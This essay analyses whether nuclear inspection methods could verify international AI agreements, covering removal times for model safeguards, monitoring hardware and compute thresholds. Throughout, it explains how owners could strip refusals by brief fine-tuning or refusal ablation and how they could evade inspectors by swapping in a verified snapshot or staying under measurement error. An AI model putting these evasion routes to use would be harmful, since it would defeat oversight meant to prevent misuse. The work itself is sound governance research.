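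Random schedules have practical limits too. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that a facility might refuse access at 2:17 on a Sunday morning, or that access might be impossible. An owner would then know the hours when no check could happen, and a six-hour removal could be finished overnight.

### Removal times long enough to use

The most frequent visits that the IAEA's timeliness goals require are about monthly. If inspectors rechecked a model monthly, took a week to analyse the results and needed a month to respond, the removal time would have to be at least 67 days, or nearly ten weeks. With a one-day analysis and a response within a week, it would have to be at least about five and a half weeks. Weekly checks would reduce this to about two weeks, though few inspectorates could sustain that pace for many models. If the removal time were any shorter, checks scheduled by the IAEA's method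 would either be impractical or come too late to stop the violation.

No measured removal time is that long, although researchers have no reliable figure yet for large models that never learned the dangerous material. Better safeguards could lengthen the time, but not beyond the weeks or months it takes to train a leading model, because an owner with enough chips and data can always train a replacement without the safeguard. If training the replacement took three months, inspectors would have to return about every 54 days, which is a reasonable schedule. The IAEA's method could therefore work for a model whose safeguards were nearly as hard to remove as the model was to build, but nobody has shown that such a model exists.

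For other models, periodic checks could still deter violations or limit exposure, but governments that insisted on prevention would need something besides these checks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes requiring owners to switch off AI chips if inspectors cannot get enough assurance that the chips are not being used in prohibited ways. Inspectors or approved devices would then continually verify that the chips stayed off.

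## Apart from speed, where does the comparison fail?

Suppose a developer built a model safeguard that took even a prepared owner a year to remove. Allowing a week for analysis and a month for a response, inspectors would need to return only every 328 days, which is easily manageable. But most of the other differences between uranium and AI models would still cause problems.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She lists the broader objections that critics usually raise, including that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, that it is hard to detect, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close match, because it helps to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is a good reason to study the comparison, but negotiators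 who want to copy an inspection rule need the two cases to match on whatever the rule relies on.

### Copying leaves nothing missing

Nuclear inspection relies heavily on bookkeeping. Inspectors take the stock at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they find at the end. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for" (MUF):

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

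PB and PE are the measured stocks at the beginning and end, X is everything added and Y is everything removed. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30, it should have 110. If inspectors find only 102, then 8 kilograms are missing, which is a significant quantity. Plants that handle powders and liquids always show some difference because of measurement error, but the difference should be zero where the material comes in countable items.

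The owner of a model can copy the weights and strip the safeguards from the copy. The original stays where it was, so the accounting used for nuclear material would show nothing missing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also contrasts chips, which inspectors could count much as they count nuclear material, with weights, which anyone with access can copy without physical limit.

Slower removal would not solve this, because inspectors checking after 328 days would still find the verified snapshot intact, no matter how far the owner had got with the copy.

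Inspectors could account for chips instead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds that high-end chips are fairly specialised and take up a lot of space, while datasets and algorithms take up very little. A slow removal would help inspectors if it was slow because it needed a lot of computing, since a cluster that spent a year on an undeclared job would give them many chances to notice it.

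Inspectors would have to know where the chips were, and the IAEA has had the same difficulty with nuclear plants. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities that standard IAEA inspections failed to reveal. Chips may be harder to find than nuclear material because they are not radioactive and border detectors cannot pick them up.

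### One copy is enough

Inspectors use the significant quantity to judge how much missing material should worry them. A state cannot build a bomb from 100 grams of hidden plutonium, and the IAEA can exempt gram quantities used in instruments from inspection. A second bomb would take roughly another 8 kilograms.

A model has no such minimum, because a single copy of an altered model has all its abilities. A copy is also easy to store. At two bytes per weight, a model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 gigabytes, so two copies would fit on a two-terabyte drive, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* prices at $90.

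Even if altering an AI model took a year, copying the altered version would take minutes. A single missed violation could therefore do far more damage than the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium. If the owner published the altered weights, inspectors could not recall them.

A model on a drive does nothing until someone runs it, however, and running many copies of a large model takes hardware that inspectors can count. If each copy needs a server with eight GPUs, a thousand copies need 8,000 GPUs. Counting chips is therefore a good way to check for harms that depend on scale, such as flooding a country with propaganda or attacking thousands of networks at once. An agreement could set a threshold number of chips for such harms, somewhat like the IAEA's significant quantity of nuclear material.

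The comparison works poorly for a small group that wants an AI system's help with a pathogen, since one server may be all the group needs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only activities that use thousands of chips, and it concedes that a frontier model might be dangerous on a smaller scale. Nobody has proposed a convincing minimum amount of hardware for that case, and there may not be one.

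### Putting the original back

An owner could also run an altered model between visits and load the verified snapshot before the inspectors arrive. Because this would be the same model the inspectors had verified, its files would match the recorded ones and it would pass every behavioural test it had passed before.

Nuclear inspectors face similar tricks. The IAEA's glossary lists several concealment methods, including borrowing material from another facility for the duration of an inspection and replacing missing fuel with dummies. These methods are riskier than swapping files, because borrowed material leaves a gap at the other facility and a dummy can fail a measurement, while keeping a spare copy of the original model costs almost nothing.

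Nuclear work is also harder to clean up. Centrifuges that produce weapons-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles, which inspectors can detect some distance away. Baker describes how the IAEA sampled three suspected sites in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain. Baker sees no obvious AI equivalent. Fine-tuning a copy doesn't change the original, so once the owner deletes the copy, the remaining weights contain no evidence of the fine-tuning.

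Computer logs or staff members' memories could still provide evidence outside the weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a violation. But it says interviews and whistleblowers probably wouldn't reliably reveal small-scale use of a model, because so few people need to know about it. The same goes for removing a safeguard with a few dozen examples.

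How long the removal takes hardly matters here, because it delays only the first alteration. An owner who spent a year making an altered model could then switch between it and the original in minutes before every later visit. Visits alone would not catch this, whether yearly or weekly, but monitoring the machines between visits might.

### A figure that can fall overnight

The IAEA's 2001 and 2022 glossaries give the same conversion times. Removal times are unlikely to stay valid for that long, because they depend on the best method anyone has found. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model withstood 10,000 training steps, but Rosati and colleagues later brought the same, unaltered model close to an unfiltered one in 293 steps.

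The two experiments used different standards of success, so the ratio between them is only a rough guide. But a one-year removal time reduced by the same factor of 34 would be about eleven days. Inspectors who had left a month earlier would not be due back for nearly ten months.

Breakout time can fall as well. Iran's newer centrifuges do about six times as much work as the IR-1, so 5,060 of them could produce a bomb's worth of uranium in about two months instead of a year. For this reason, the JCPOA restricted the newer machines separately. Nuclear times are therefore not fixed, and the IAEA's table has stayed steady partly because the agency is reluctant to revise the figures.

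A state has to build better centrifuges and install them one by one. At its fastest, Iran installed about 6,000 machines in a year, while inspectors watched. A faster way to remove an AI model's safeguards is software, so whoever discovers it can use it on every similar model the same day. The discoverer can also keep it secret, and inspectors might not learn that the removal time had fallen until long after someone had used the method.

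An agreement could allow a wide margin and require a new measurement whenever researchers publish a faster method, but that would help only with published methods. A removal time based on the cost of training a replacement model would be more dependable than one that relies on nobody having found a shortcut. Even that cost falls as training methods improve, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists this kind of progress among the core difficulties of verification.

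### After the safeguards are gone

Conversion time ends when a state has made the metal parts of a bomb, which it must still assemble. Even if inspectors find the diversion late, other governments may therefore have time to try to seize or destroy the material. An altered model needs no assembly, so it is ready as soon as its owner loads it.

How much this matters depends on what the user wants from the model. An attack on computer networks could start the same day. Making a pathogen would take laboratory work that could last months and might fail. The time from the start of the removal to the harm could then be as long as some nuclear conversion times, even if the removal took only hours.

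Those months would be of limited use to an AI inspectorate, though. A state cannot finish a bomb without its plutonium, but a user who has copied down a model's advice no longer needs the model. The police or intelligence agencies, rather than inspectors, would then have to find the user's laboratory. Outside evidence may not help them much either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that governments could spot a powerful model from its effects once it was widely deployed in the economy, but that its use in cyber operations might be hard to detect.

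The lack of an assembly step is a serious problem mainly because removal is so fast. If removal took a year, this difference would matter less than any of the others. Inspectors who found the work half done would have six months to stop it, and a few extra weeks for assembly would make little difference.

### Routine updates

Developers often change their models for ordinary reasons, so the verified snapshot may be out of date within weeks. A recheck that only compares files would raise an alarm over every bug fix.

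Nuclear material also moves and changes constantly. Operators record each receipt, shipment, loss and gain under a two-letter code, and even renaming a batch has a code. States must also send the IAEA new design information when they plan a relevant change to a plant. Inspectors compare what they find with the updated accounts, so they do not expect a plant to look the same as on their last visit.

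An AI agreement could similarly require the owner to declare each update in a secure log. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using such a log to limit how much a model may change between testing and wide release.

It is unclear what unit such accounts should use. Kilograms of plutonium measure well how much bomb-making material a state has, but the size of a change to a model is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals with 51 examples, while a harmless update might use millions. An owner could therefore comply with a limit on the size of changes and still remove the safeguards.

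Inspectors would therefore have to test the behaviour of updated models. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that evaluators have nothing equivalent for AI capabilities. Their tests can show that a model has a particular ability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

A long removal time would make updates more of a problem, because more of them would happen between inspections. If the developer updated the model monthly and inspectors came every 328 days, they would find a model about ten versions later than the one they had tested. Nobody would have measured the new version's removal time, which might be much shorter. To rely on the original figure, inspectors would have to recheck the model after each significant update, so the developer's release schedule would determine how often they came.

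### Baker's case for qualified optimism

Baker provides some of the strongest support for learning from nuclear verification. Baker studied three groups of agreements: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. Baker examined how verification worked in each group and what it had missed, and used treaty texts and histories of the negotiations to work out what governments had objected to.

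The record was fairly good. The strongest widely used system in each group had no known major failures, although weaker predecessors had missed serious violations. Some of the strong systems had faced few real tests. Baker found that in about 50 years, no state was known to have tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under a comprehensive IAEA agreement, which covers all of a state's nuclear material.

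This may mean that inspections deterred diversion, or that governments seeking a bomb preferred to build secret plants. Either way, the IAEA's timeliness goals have apparently never been tested against the kind of diversion they were designed for, so their long use is weak evidence that the same method would catch a determined owner of an AI model.

Baker then considered the main obstacles to verifying an AI treaty, which were secrecy, cost, and a lack of legal authority and precedent. For each, Baker asked whether nuclear negotiators had overcome something at least as difficult. On secrecy, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Under a later treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted warheads beneath soft covers that hid their design.

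Baker concluded that the foreseeable obstacles would be manageable if governments prepared for them, and called this "qualified optimism". Governments would need affordable ways to check AI hardware without exposing the data and software on it. They would also need to set up a limited inspection system early, so they could strengthen it when the political will arose. The IAEA's system grew this way, from covering research reactors to covering all of a state's declared nuclear facilities.

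This conclusion applies to training that uses thousands of specialised chips with built-in verification features. Baker chose this case because chips are easier to track than algorithms or data. The estimate that inspections would cost very roughly the same as nuclear ones, or less, also assumes that inspectors can focus on data centres and that nobody can evade the rules by using ordinary consumer chips.

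Small modifications fall outside these limits. Two thousand chips running for two months provide about 2.9 million GPU-hours, while removing the refusals from a model with 405 billion weights would take perhaps six and a half GPU-hours. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.2% when inspectors account for the material at a uranium enrichment plant, and 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant. If AI inspectors could account for computing to within 0.2%, they would still be unsure about some 5,800 GPU-hours, which is enough to remove the refusals nearly 900 times.

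Later proposals have similar limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and four colleagues, warns that small-scale use of a model could go undetected within the margins of error of sensors such as power meters. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres. They expect rough measurements of energy use to reveal only large violations.

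Even a removal that took a year might be too small to detect. If it was slow because each training step had to wait for the one before, the owner might need only eight chips, or 0.4% of a cluster of 2,000, which is close to the margin of error. If it kept all 2,000 chips busy for the year, it would be as large as the training runs Baker had in mind, and the case for optimism would apply to it too.

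## What do nuclear inspectors do when periodic visits are too slow, and could AI inspectors do the same?

A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel holds only low enriched uranium, which has a conversion time of three to twelve months in the IAEA's table. At a large commercial plant, that estimate can be far too long. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, modelled a plant with a capacity of 4 million SWU a year, about 800 times what the JCPOA left Iran. If the operator re-piped the whole plant and had a month's output of 5% uranium on hand, it could make about 13 bombs' worth of weapons-grade uranium in three days. A plant an eighth of the size could make 1.7 bombs' worth.

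Goldston and colleagues think that re-piping might add only days. Cochran quotes an estimate by the physicist Marvin Miller that a centrifuge plant then reaches full output within hours, while the older gaseous diffusion plants needed months. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) acknowledges that a plant might produce a significant quantity faster than the agency had previously assumed. Monthly visits could miss the whole process, just as they could miss the conversion of plutonium metal in seven to ten days.

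The IAEA therefore supplements its scheduled visits with seals and cameras, surprise visits, inspectors who stay on site, and instruments that measure continuously. Researchers have proposed an AI counterpart to each. Three papers assess how ready these counterparts are: *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Baker and colleagues, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* by Scher and Thiergart.

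### Seals and cameras, and records of chip use

To avoid measuring a container of plutonium again on every visit, inspectors attach a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it, and they point a camera at the storage area. If the seal is intact and the recording has no gaps, the earlier measurement still holds. The IAEA calls this maintaining "continuity of knowledge". Newer cameras can send images to IAEA headquarters between visits.

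Seals and cameras work best on material that is supposed to stay put. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) points out that inspectors cannot seal or film large parts of reprocessing plants because the plants have so many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks. A long gap in the record also does lasting damage. After the attacks on Iran, the IAEA (2025) warned that the longer it was unable to verify the country's declared material, the greater the risk that it could give no assurance about that material.

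A camera in a data centre could show that nobody had moved or opened the chips. But the footage would look the same whether the operator was using them to answer customers' questions or to remove a model's safeguards, so inspectors would also need a record of the computing.

Most proposals for such a record rely on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Even a small change to the file produces a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. A developer could give inspectors a hash of each piece of work as it happened and keep the work secret. If inspectors later asked about a particular day, the developer would reveal the data under controlled conditions, and a matching hash would prove that nobody had altered it since the developer submitted the hash.

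*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the idea to an entire data centre. Equipment on its external link would hash and timestamp all traffic in and out. The developer would have to show, on request, that its declared work matched the traffic. Like a seal, this record preserves evidence for later, so it gives early warning only if somebody checks it promptly.

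### Surprise visits and random recomputation

In the early 1980s, the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia worked out how the IAEA should inspect centrifuge plants. Plant operators worried that inspectors in the centrifuge halls would learn trade secrets, but the IAEA needed some element of surprise. The six countries' plan, known as the Hexapartite approach, called for a limited number of unannounced visits, with access to the halls at two hours' notice.

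Inspectors compare the piping with photographs of the layout they verified earlier. They look for rearranged cascades, extra valves, and new points where an operator could feed in or withdraw uranium. They can spot these changes on the day of the visit. Since 1996 they have also collected particles from surfaces in the halls. This takes longer to give a result but can reveal enrichment that has already stopped. Miller thought this had dramatically improved confidence in the inspections.

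However, Miller noted that the IAEA could not verify a plant's enrichment capacity, so inspectors could not detect low enriched uranium produced above the declared rate. The IAEA's 2019 guide also refers to weaknesses in the approach and describes newer measures that partly address them.

Unannounced inspections are also infrequent, usually taking place several times a year according to the guide. If inspectors made six a year at random times, the chance of at least one in any given ten days would be only about 15%. Such inspections are therefore more useful for following up an alarm than for raising one.

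AI inspectors could check a developer's records by random selection, as the IAEA does at enrichment plants, where it aims to verify at least 20% of the uranium flowing through. They would choose random segments of the logged work and run them again on chips they trusted, starting from the recorded weights and data. Repeated runs can differ slightly, so they would have to allow a margin, much as nuclear inspectors do for measurement error. A difference larger than that margin would mean the log was wrong.

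Suppose inspectors re-run a share s of the segments, and k segments in the log are false. The chance that they pick at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If inspectors re-run a random 1% of the log, they have a 95% chance of finding a violation that affects 300 segments, but only a 1% chance of finding one that affects a single segment. Random recomputation therefore works well for checking a training run that lasts for months, but poorly for a modification that takes less than an hour. To re-run everything, inspectors would need about as much computing power as the developer.

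### Inspectors on site, and hardware in the data centre

Reprocessing plants continually produce separated plutonium, which a prepared state could turn into weapon parts within weeks. At some large plants, inspectors stay on site to watch transfers and take samples without delay. This helps them detect diversion sooner, but does little to make the plant's accounts more precise.

Kuperman and colleagues take the example of a plant that processes 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, with a measurement uncertainty of 1%. Accounting alone would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss only if the loss reached 246 kilograms of plutonium, or more than 30 significant quantities. The figure can be reconstructed in a few steps, assuming that the fuel contains slightly less than 1% plutonium:

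- The year's fuel contains about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium, so an error of 1% is 75 kilograms.
- To keep the chance of a false alarm to 5%, inspectors must ignore any apparent loss below 1.645 × 75, or about 123 kilograms.
- For a 95% chance of exceeding that threshold, the real loss has to be another 123 kilograms larger.

On the same assumptions, a loss of 8 kilograms would trigger an alarm only about 6% of the time, barely more often than if nothing were missing. Plants cannot stop for a full count often enough to solve this, so they must estimate the material in their equipment while it runs. Kuperman and colleagues also cite a 2009 report by the International Panel on Fissile Materials that recommended random inspections at short notice instead of a continuous presence, partly to save money.

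An inspector stationed in a data centre would see very little, so the AI counterpart is equipment that stays there. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which record a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use and temperature. Trusted computers would compare the samples and measurements with what the declared work should produce. A mismatch could show that the chips were doing extra or different work.

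This equipment could collect data continuously, but analyzing the data would take more time. It also shares the main weakness of plutonium accounting. Inspectors would infer what happened from imperfect measurements, and a job as small as removing a model's safeguards could fall within the measurement error.

### Online monitors, and proof of which model is running

The Iran nuclear deal (JCPOA) introduced an instrument that measures enrichment while a plant is running. According to the US Department of Energy, the technology was first developed to monitor a US–Russian agreement on diluting highly enriched uranium. The IAEA sped up the instrument's development for the Iran deal, as World Nuclear News' *Implementation day for JCPOA* reports, and first used the monitor in Iran in January 2016.

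A gamma-ray detector on the outlet pipe measures the uranium-235 in the gas, while pressure and temperature sensors are used to determine the total uranium. The ratio of the two is the enrichment level. Inspectors previously shipped samples to a laboratory and waited three weeks or longer for results. The monitor also sits outside the centrifuge halls, so it exposes fewer of the operator's secrets.

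In July 2019, Iran announced that it was enriching uranium beyond the deal's 3.67% limit. Israel Hayom's *IAEA confirms Iran breached nuclear deal's uranium enrichment limit* (2019) reports that inspectors confirmed this on 8 July using the online monitors. The monitors were fast, but this was an easy test because Iran had already announced the violation.

Goldston and colleagues describe how monitors like these could support a much faster response. Each instrument would send a two-bit message, perhaps every six hours, reporting whether it was working and whether a person needed to check the plant. Inspectors based nearby could then request access at two hours' notice. If they found serious misuse or the operator refused them entry, the IAEA's director general could call a board meeting within hours. In the best case, governments would know within about a day, before the plant had finished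 three days of production.

False alarms would have to be extremely rare. The model plant's 24 enrichment monitors would send about 35,000 messages a year. If one in a thousand were a false alarm, inspectors would face about 35 a year from this plant alone.

The monitors also depend on the state's consent. In December 2024, Iran agreed to more frequent and intensive inspections at Fordow after sharply increasing its production of uranium enriched to 60% there (Murphy, 2024, *Iran Accepts Tougher Oversight at Fordow Enrichment Plant, IAEA Reports*). The attacks ended those inspections half a year later.

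For AI, the closest counterpart to an enrichment monitor is cryptographic proof of which weights are running. *KNOX* (2026) describes a design in which secure hardware hashes the model's weights once per run, then links that hash to each input and output. Inspectors who know the hash of the verified snapshot can confirm that the snapshot produced a given answer. They could check this continuously and would immediately detect a change to even one weight.

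The proof gives inspectors less information than an enrichment monitor, which measures the property they care about. A new hash shows only that the model has changed, so inspectors would still have to test each undeclared version.

Parts of this technology are already on sale. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in protected hardware and lets outsiders verify which versions it has approved. Yet *Beyond Training* (2026) found that the main AI services of Google and Amazon did not offer customers such proof, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document any equivalent. It predicts that companies could comply if a regulator set a deadline of two to three years.

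*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the technology less favorably, as still needing research before governments could rely on it for AI chips. The two assessments probably differ because they consider different uses. A company that wants to reassure its customers needs less protection than a treaty whose inspectors must trust chips held by a rival government.

Mathematical proofs could reduce the need to trust the chips, but they are slow. Existing systems can take hundreds of seconds to prove that a model with billions of weights produced a given answer, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method needs less computation because it checks only a small random sample of the steps between the input and the output.

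### How ready are the AI measures?

The three reports on AI verification predate 2026 but cover the widest range of measures. They give the following assessments:

| Measure | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of which weights are running | Some chips have the basic features, but security problems remain. Replacing 4 million chips would cost about $120 billion | Existing features could spread quickly; new ones would take several years | Basic versions should arrive soon, but may not be secure enough against governments |
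| Tamper-evident records | Data centres already have cameras; complete logs of chip activity need more research | Hashing all network traffic uses mature technology, but the cost and time at scale are unknown | Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately |
| Verification hardware | Can be added to existing chips, but may require millions of devices | First devices possible after several months of focused work | One type of secure processor could be ready to fit in under two years |
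| Random recomputation | Needs small trusted clusters and solutions to open technical problems | Needs a neutral data centre that both sides have verified | Needs computers that both sides trust, "a tall order" |

The estimate of several months covers only simple devices with a narrow purpose. A working inspection system would also need the neutral data centre, secure installation and an agreed way to interpret the results. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

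According to Baker and colleagues, precise measurements might require one sensor or network tap for every chip, and Nvidia alone was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024. One sensor per rack of servers would be much cheaper but would leave more room for error. The most thorough network taps would also require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips.

Scher and Thiergart think that physical access can often make up for missing technology. An agreement signed soon could therefore begin with visits, chip counts and cameras, then add proof of which model was running as the hardware improved. The early measures would show where the chips were but give much less evidence of what they were doing.

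### Machines that nobody has declared

All these measures apply only to machines that inspectors know about and can reach. An enrichment monitor at Natanz cannot measure uranium elsewhere. Miller estimated that a secret plant able to produce 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year might occupy only 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts. Under the JCPOA, the IAEA tried to address this problem by continuously watching the places where Iran made and stored its centrifuges.

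Baker and colleagues suggest something similar for AI chips. Inspectors would track a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction, to check that nobody was assembling a large undeclared cluster. People who owned only a few chips might be exempt, which would protect ordinary users' privacy and keep costs down. But those few chips would be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

A register that let inspectors account for 99.99% of 4 million chips would guard well against secret training runs but poorly against secret fine-tuning. The 400 missing chips would be too few for the training runs that most proposals aim to control, which use thousands of chips for months. But they would fill 50 servers with eight chips each, and by the earlier estimate, a single server could fine-tune a model with 405 billion weights to remove its refusals in about 50 minutes.

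Harack and colleagues assume an agreement may have to cover small data centres, because developers could spread a large training run across many of them. They also note that the most powerful consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Extending inspections to both would reduce the gap but would be expensive and intrusive.

Inspectors could instead try to keep the weights on monitored machines. Scher and Thiergart describe using strong security to stop a model from leaving a data centre, which inspectors would then monitor closely. Baker and colleagues think built-in chip features or network taps might eventually verify this even for small-scale use. Neither approach would account for copies the owner made before monitoring began.

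### What monitoring reveals, and when

More monitoring also gives inspectors access to more secrets. In 2004, Brazil initially kept IAEA inspectors from seeing equipment at its Resende enrichment plant by hiding large areas behind walls and coverings. Brazil said it was protecting proprietary information, and the two sides reached an agreement later that year.

Daley argues that this problem could be worse for AI. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To check a declaration, inspectors might ask about a data centre's chips, network traffic and workload, but the answers could also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, or which sites supported its intelligence agencies and armed forces.

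Better analysis would help inspectors detect violations, but also extract these secrets. Even a series of simple compliance reports might reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments when combined with satellite images, power use and hiring. Governments would also have to worry about what future AI systems could learn from data they had already handed over. They might therefore share less, leaving their rivals less certain and more inclined to demand further access. Daley concludes that a better monitor can "narrow the space for agreement".

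His main remedy is "filterability", which means separating evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the inspected country verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. He cites research in which leaks fell in six limited tasks, but doubts that anyone has shown it would work across a whole agreement.

Confirming the identity of a known model is easier than the case Daley considers. A hash does not reveal the weights, and inspectors may only need to know whether it matches. The dates of any changes would show how often the developer updated the model, but this is far less sensitive than a full record of a data centre's work. Inspectors would need much wider access to show that no altered copy is running on other machines, and that would bring back the secrecy problem.

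Once the developer has copied the model, detection comes too late to serve as a warning, so Daley also recommends checks during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that increase with the seriousness of the breach. These measures could work for a training run that lasts months, because an alarm in the first week would leave time to act.

Six-hourly status messages would do much less against a modification that takes 50 minutes, because the owner could finish it between two messages. To stop it, the hardware would have to respond automatically. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would not run unapproved work, but say that making them tamper-proof would be a major technical challenge. They also suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone could block a chip, because whoever controlled the approvals could misuse them.

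## Could an agreement lengthen the time available, as the Iran deal did?

The JCPOA's negotiators started from the breakout time they wanted, about a year, and worked back to the centrifuges and uranium that Iran could keep. To do the same for a model's removal time, negotiators would list what the removal requires and ration it. If the model has only learned to refuse, removal requires only the weights, a few dozen examples, someone who knows the method, and a little computing power. Nobody can ration 51 examples or a published method, so an agreement would have to limit computing power or access to the weights.

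### Rationing the computing

By the earlier estimate, removing the refusals from a model with 405 billion weights takes perhaps six and a half GPU-hours. To make this take a year, an agreement would have to limit the owner to less than a thousandth of one GPU, and an owner with so little hardware could not run the model.

Proposed limits are far higher than that. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, four of which give figures. These four would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and the strictest would start monitoring at 10²². Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so fine-tuning the 405-billion-weight model on a million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/4,000 of that monitoring threshold. Fine-tuning a model of that size on the 305 million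 tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used would take about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, which is still below the threshold.

Lowering the threshold 4,000-fold would cover a huge number of harmless jobs. Fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the computing used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. So for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, most ordinary fine-tuning would fall below 10²² as well.

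*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) finds the same gap in European Union rules. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant, but stripping a model's safeguards takes negligible computing. Gomes cites an experiment that removed safeguards with ten examples, for less than $0.20, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

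A limit on training would also not cover refusal ablation, which requires no training. This method compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the direction in which the two differ, and removes that direction from the model. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that this takes even less computing than fine-tuning.

### Locking up the weights

An agreement might do better by controlling where the weights can be used. The developer would encrypt them so that only approved chips could decrypt them, and those chips would run the model but block retraining. Gomes favours measures of this kind, including hardware that logs training runs and limits the computing available to unverified jobs. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) describes a stronger version, in which governments hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt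 it by withholding them.

The removal time would then be the time needed to break the hardware or extract the weights from it. The JCPOA similarly put Iran's surplus centrifuges in sealed storage, and Iran would have needed time to take them out.

Nobody has published a measurement of how long it would take a government to unlock locked weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. It cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that would work against a capable government that feared getting caught. Finke makes recommendations on the assumption that governments will not have such controls.

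The locks would also come too late for a model whose weights are already public, or whose owner has kept an unlocked copy.

### Permitting only models that never learned

Third, an agreement could permit only models whose developers kept the dangerous material out of the training data. The owner's most reliable way around that safeguard is to train a replacement model, which a limit on computing would make harder. Even O'Brien and colleagues' small filtered models each took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train, which is above the threshold at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's draft.

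The draft would also make owners declare any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. On the largest cluster that owners could leave undeclared, training a replacement for one of those small models would take about 17 days. A replacement that needed 10²⁴ operations would take two years, which would leave ample time for annual inspections.

Two years is only an upper limit on the removal time, because the owner may find a shortcut, as Rosati and colleagues did when they retrained a filtered model. A party could also get around the filter by using an older model. By MIRI's count, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and many of these have public weights. If one of them already has the forbidden knowledge, a party has little reason to spend two years training another.

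Some researchers are trying to close the shortcut by slowing down harmful fine-tuning. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) develops a theory of defences that raise the number of training steps needed for a harmful purpose without making the original model worse. It separates preventing accidental misuse from defending against motivated attackers. Even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and slowing the process might prevent that. But an inspectorate has to plan for motivated attackers, and according to the paper, no known method definitively prevents the retraining of open weights.

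### A breakout time of two to three years

Limits on computing do little to lengthen removal time because the task needs so little computing. They should do more to lengthen capability breakout time, the time a party would need to advance from the AI capabilities an agreement permits to those it forbids. Training a substantially more capable model usually takes thousands of chips and extensive research, so taking away chips should slow this, as taking away centrifuges slowed enrichment.

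An essay from September 2026, written shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, takes this idea directly from the Iran deal. Most proposals for pausing AI would freeze companies at their current level, forbid capabilities that are dangerous in themselves, or cap chips and training runs. The essay instead proposes setting the permitted level based on how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from there to a gravely dangerous one. A harmless model could still be too close to the dangerous level for anyone to catch a violator in time.

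The essay proposes a breakout time of at least two to three years. It counts an AI as dangerous if it could carry out AI research and improve its successors without human help, or if it could help people attack others with biological weapons. The author wants the real breakout time to be at least a year, so that slow-moving institutions can react, but doubts that anyone can estimate it accurately. If the real time were a third of the estimate, a three-year estimate would still leave a year, but a one-year estimate would leave only four months, which the author considers too short. The author concedes that a year is somewhat arbitrary, and partly justifies it by noting that many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year. The JCPOA's negotiators gave little more justification for choosing twelve months.

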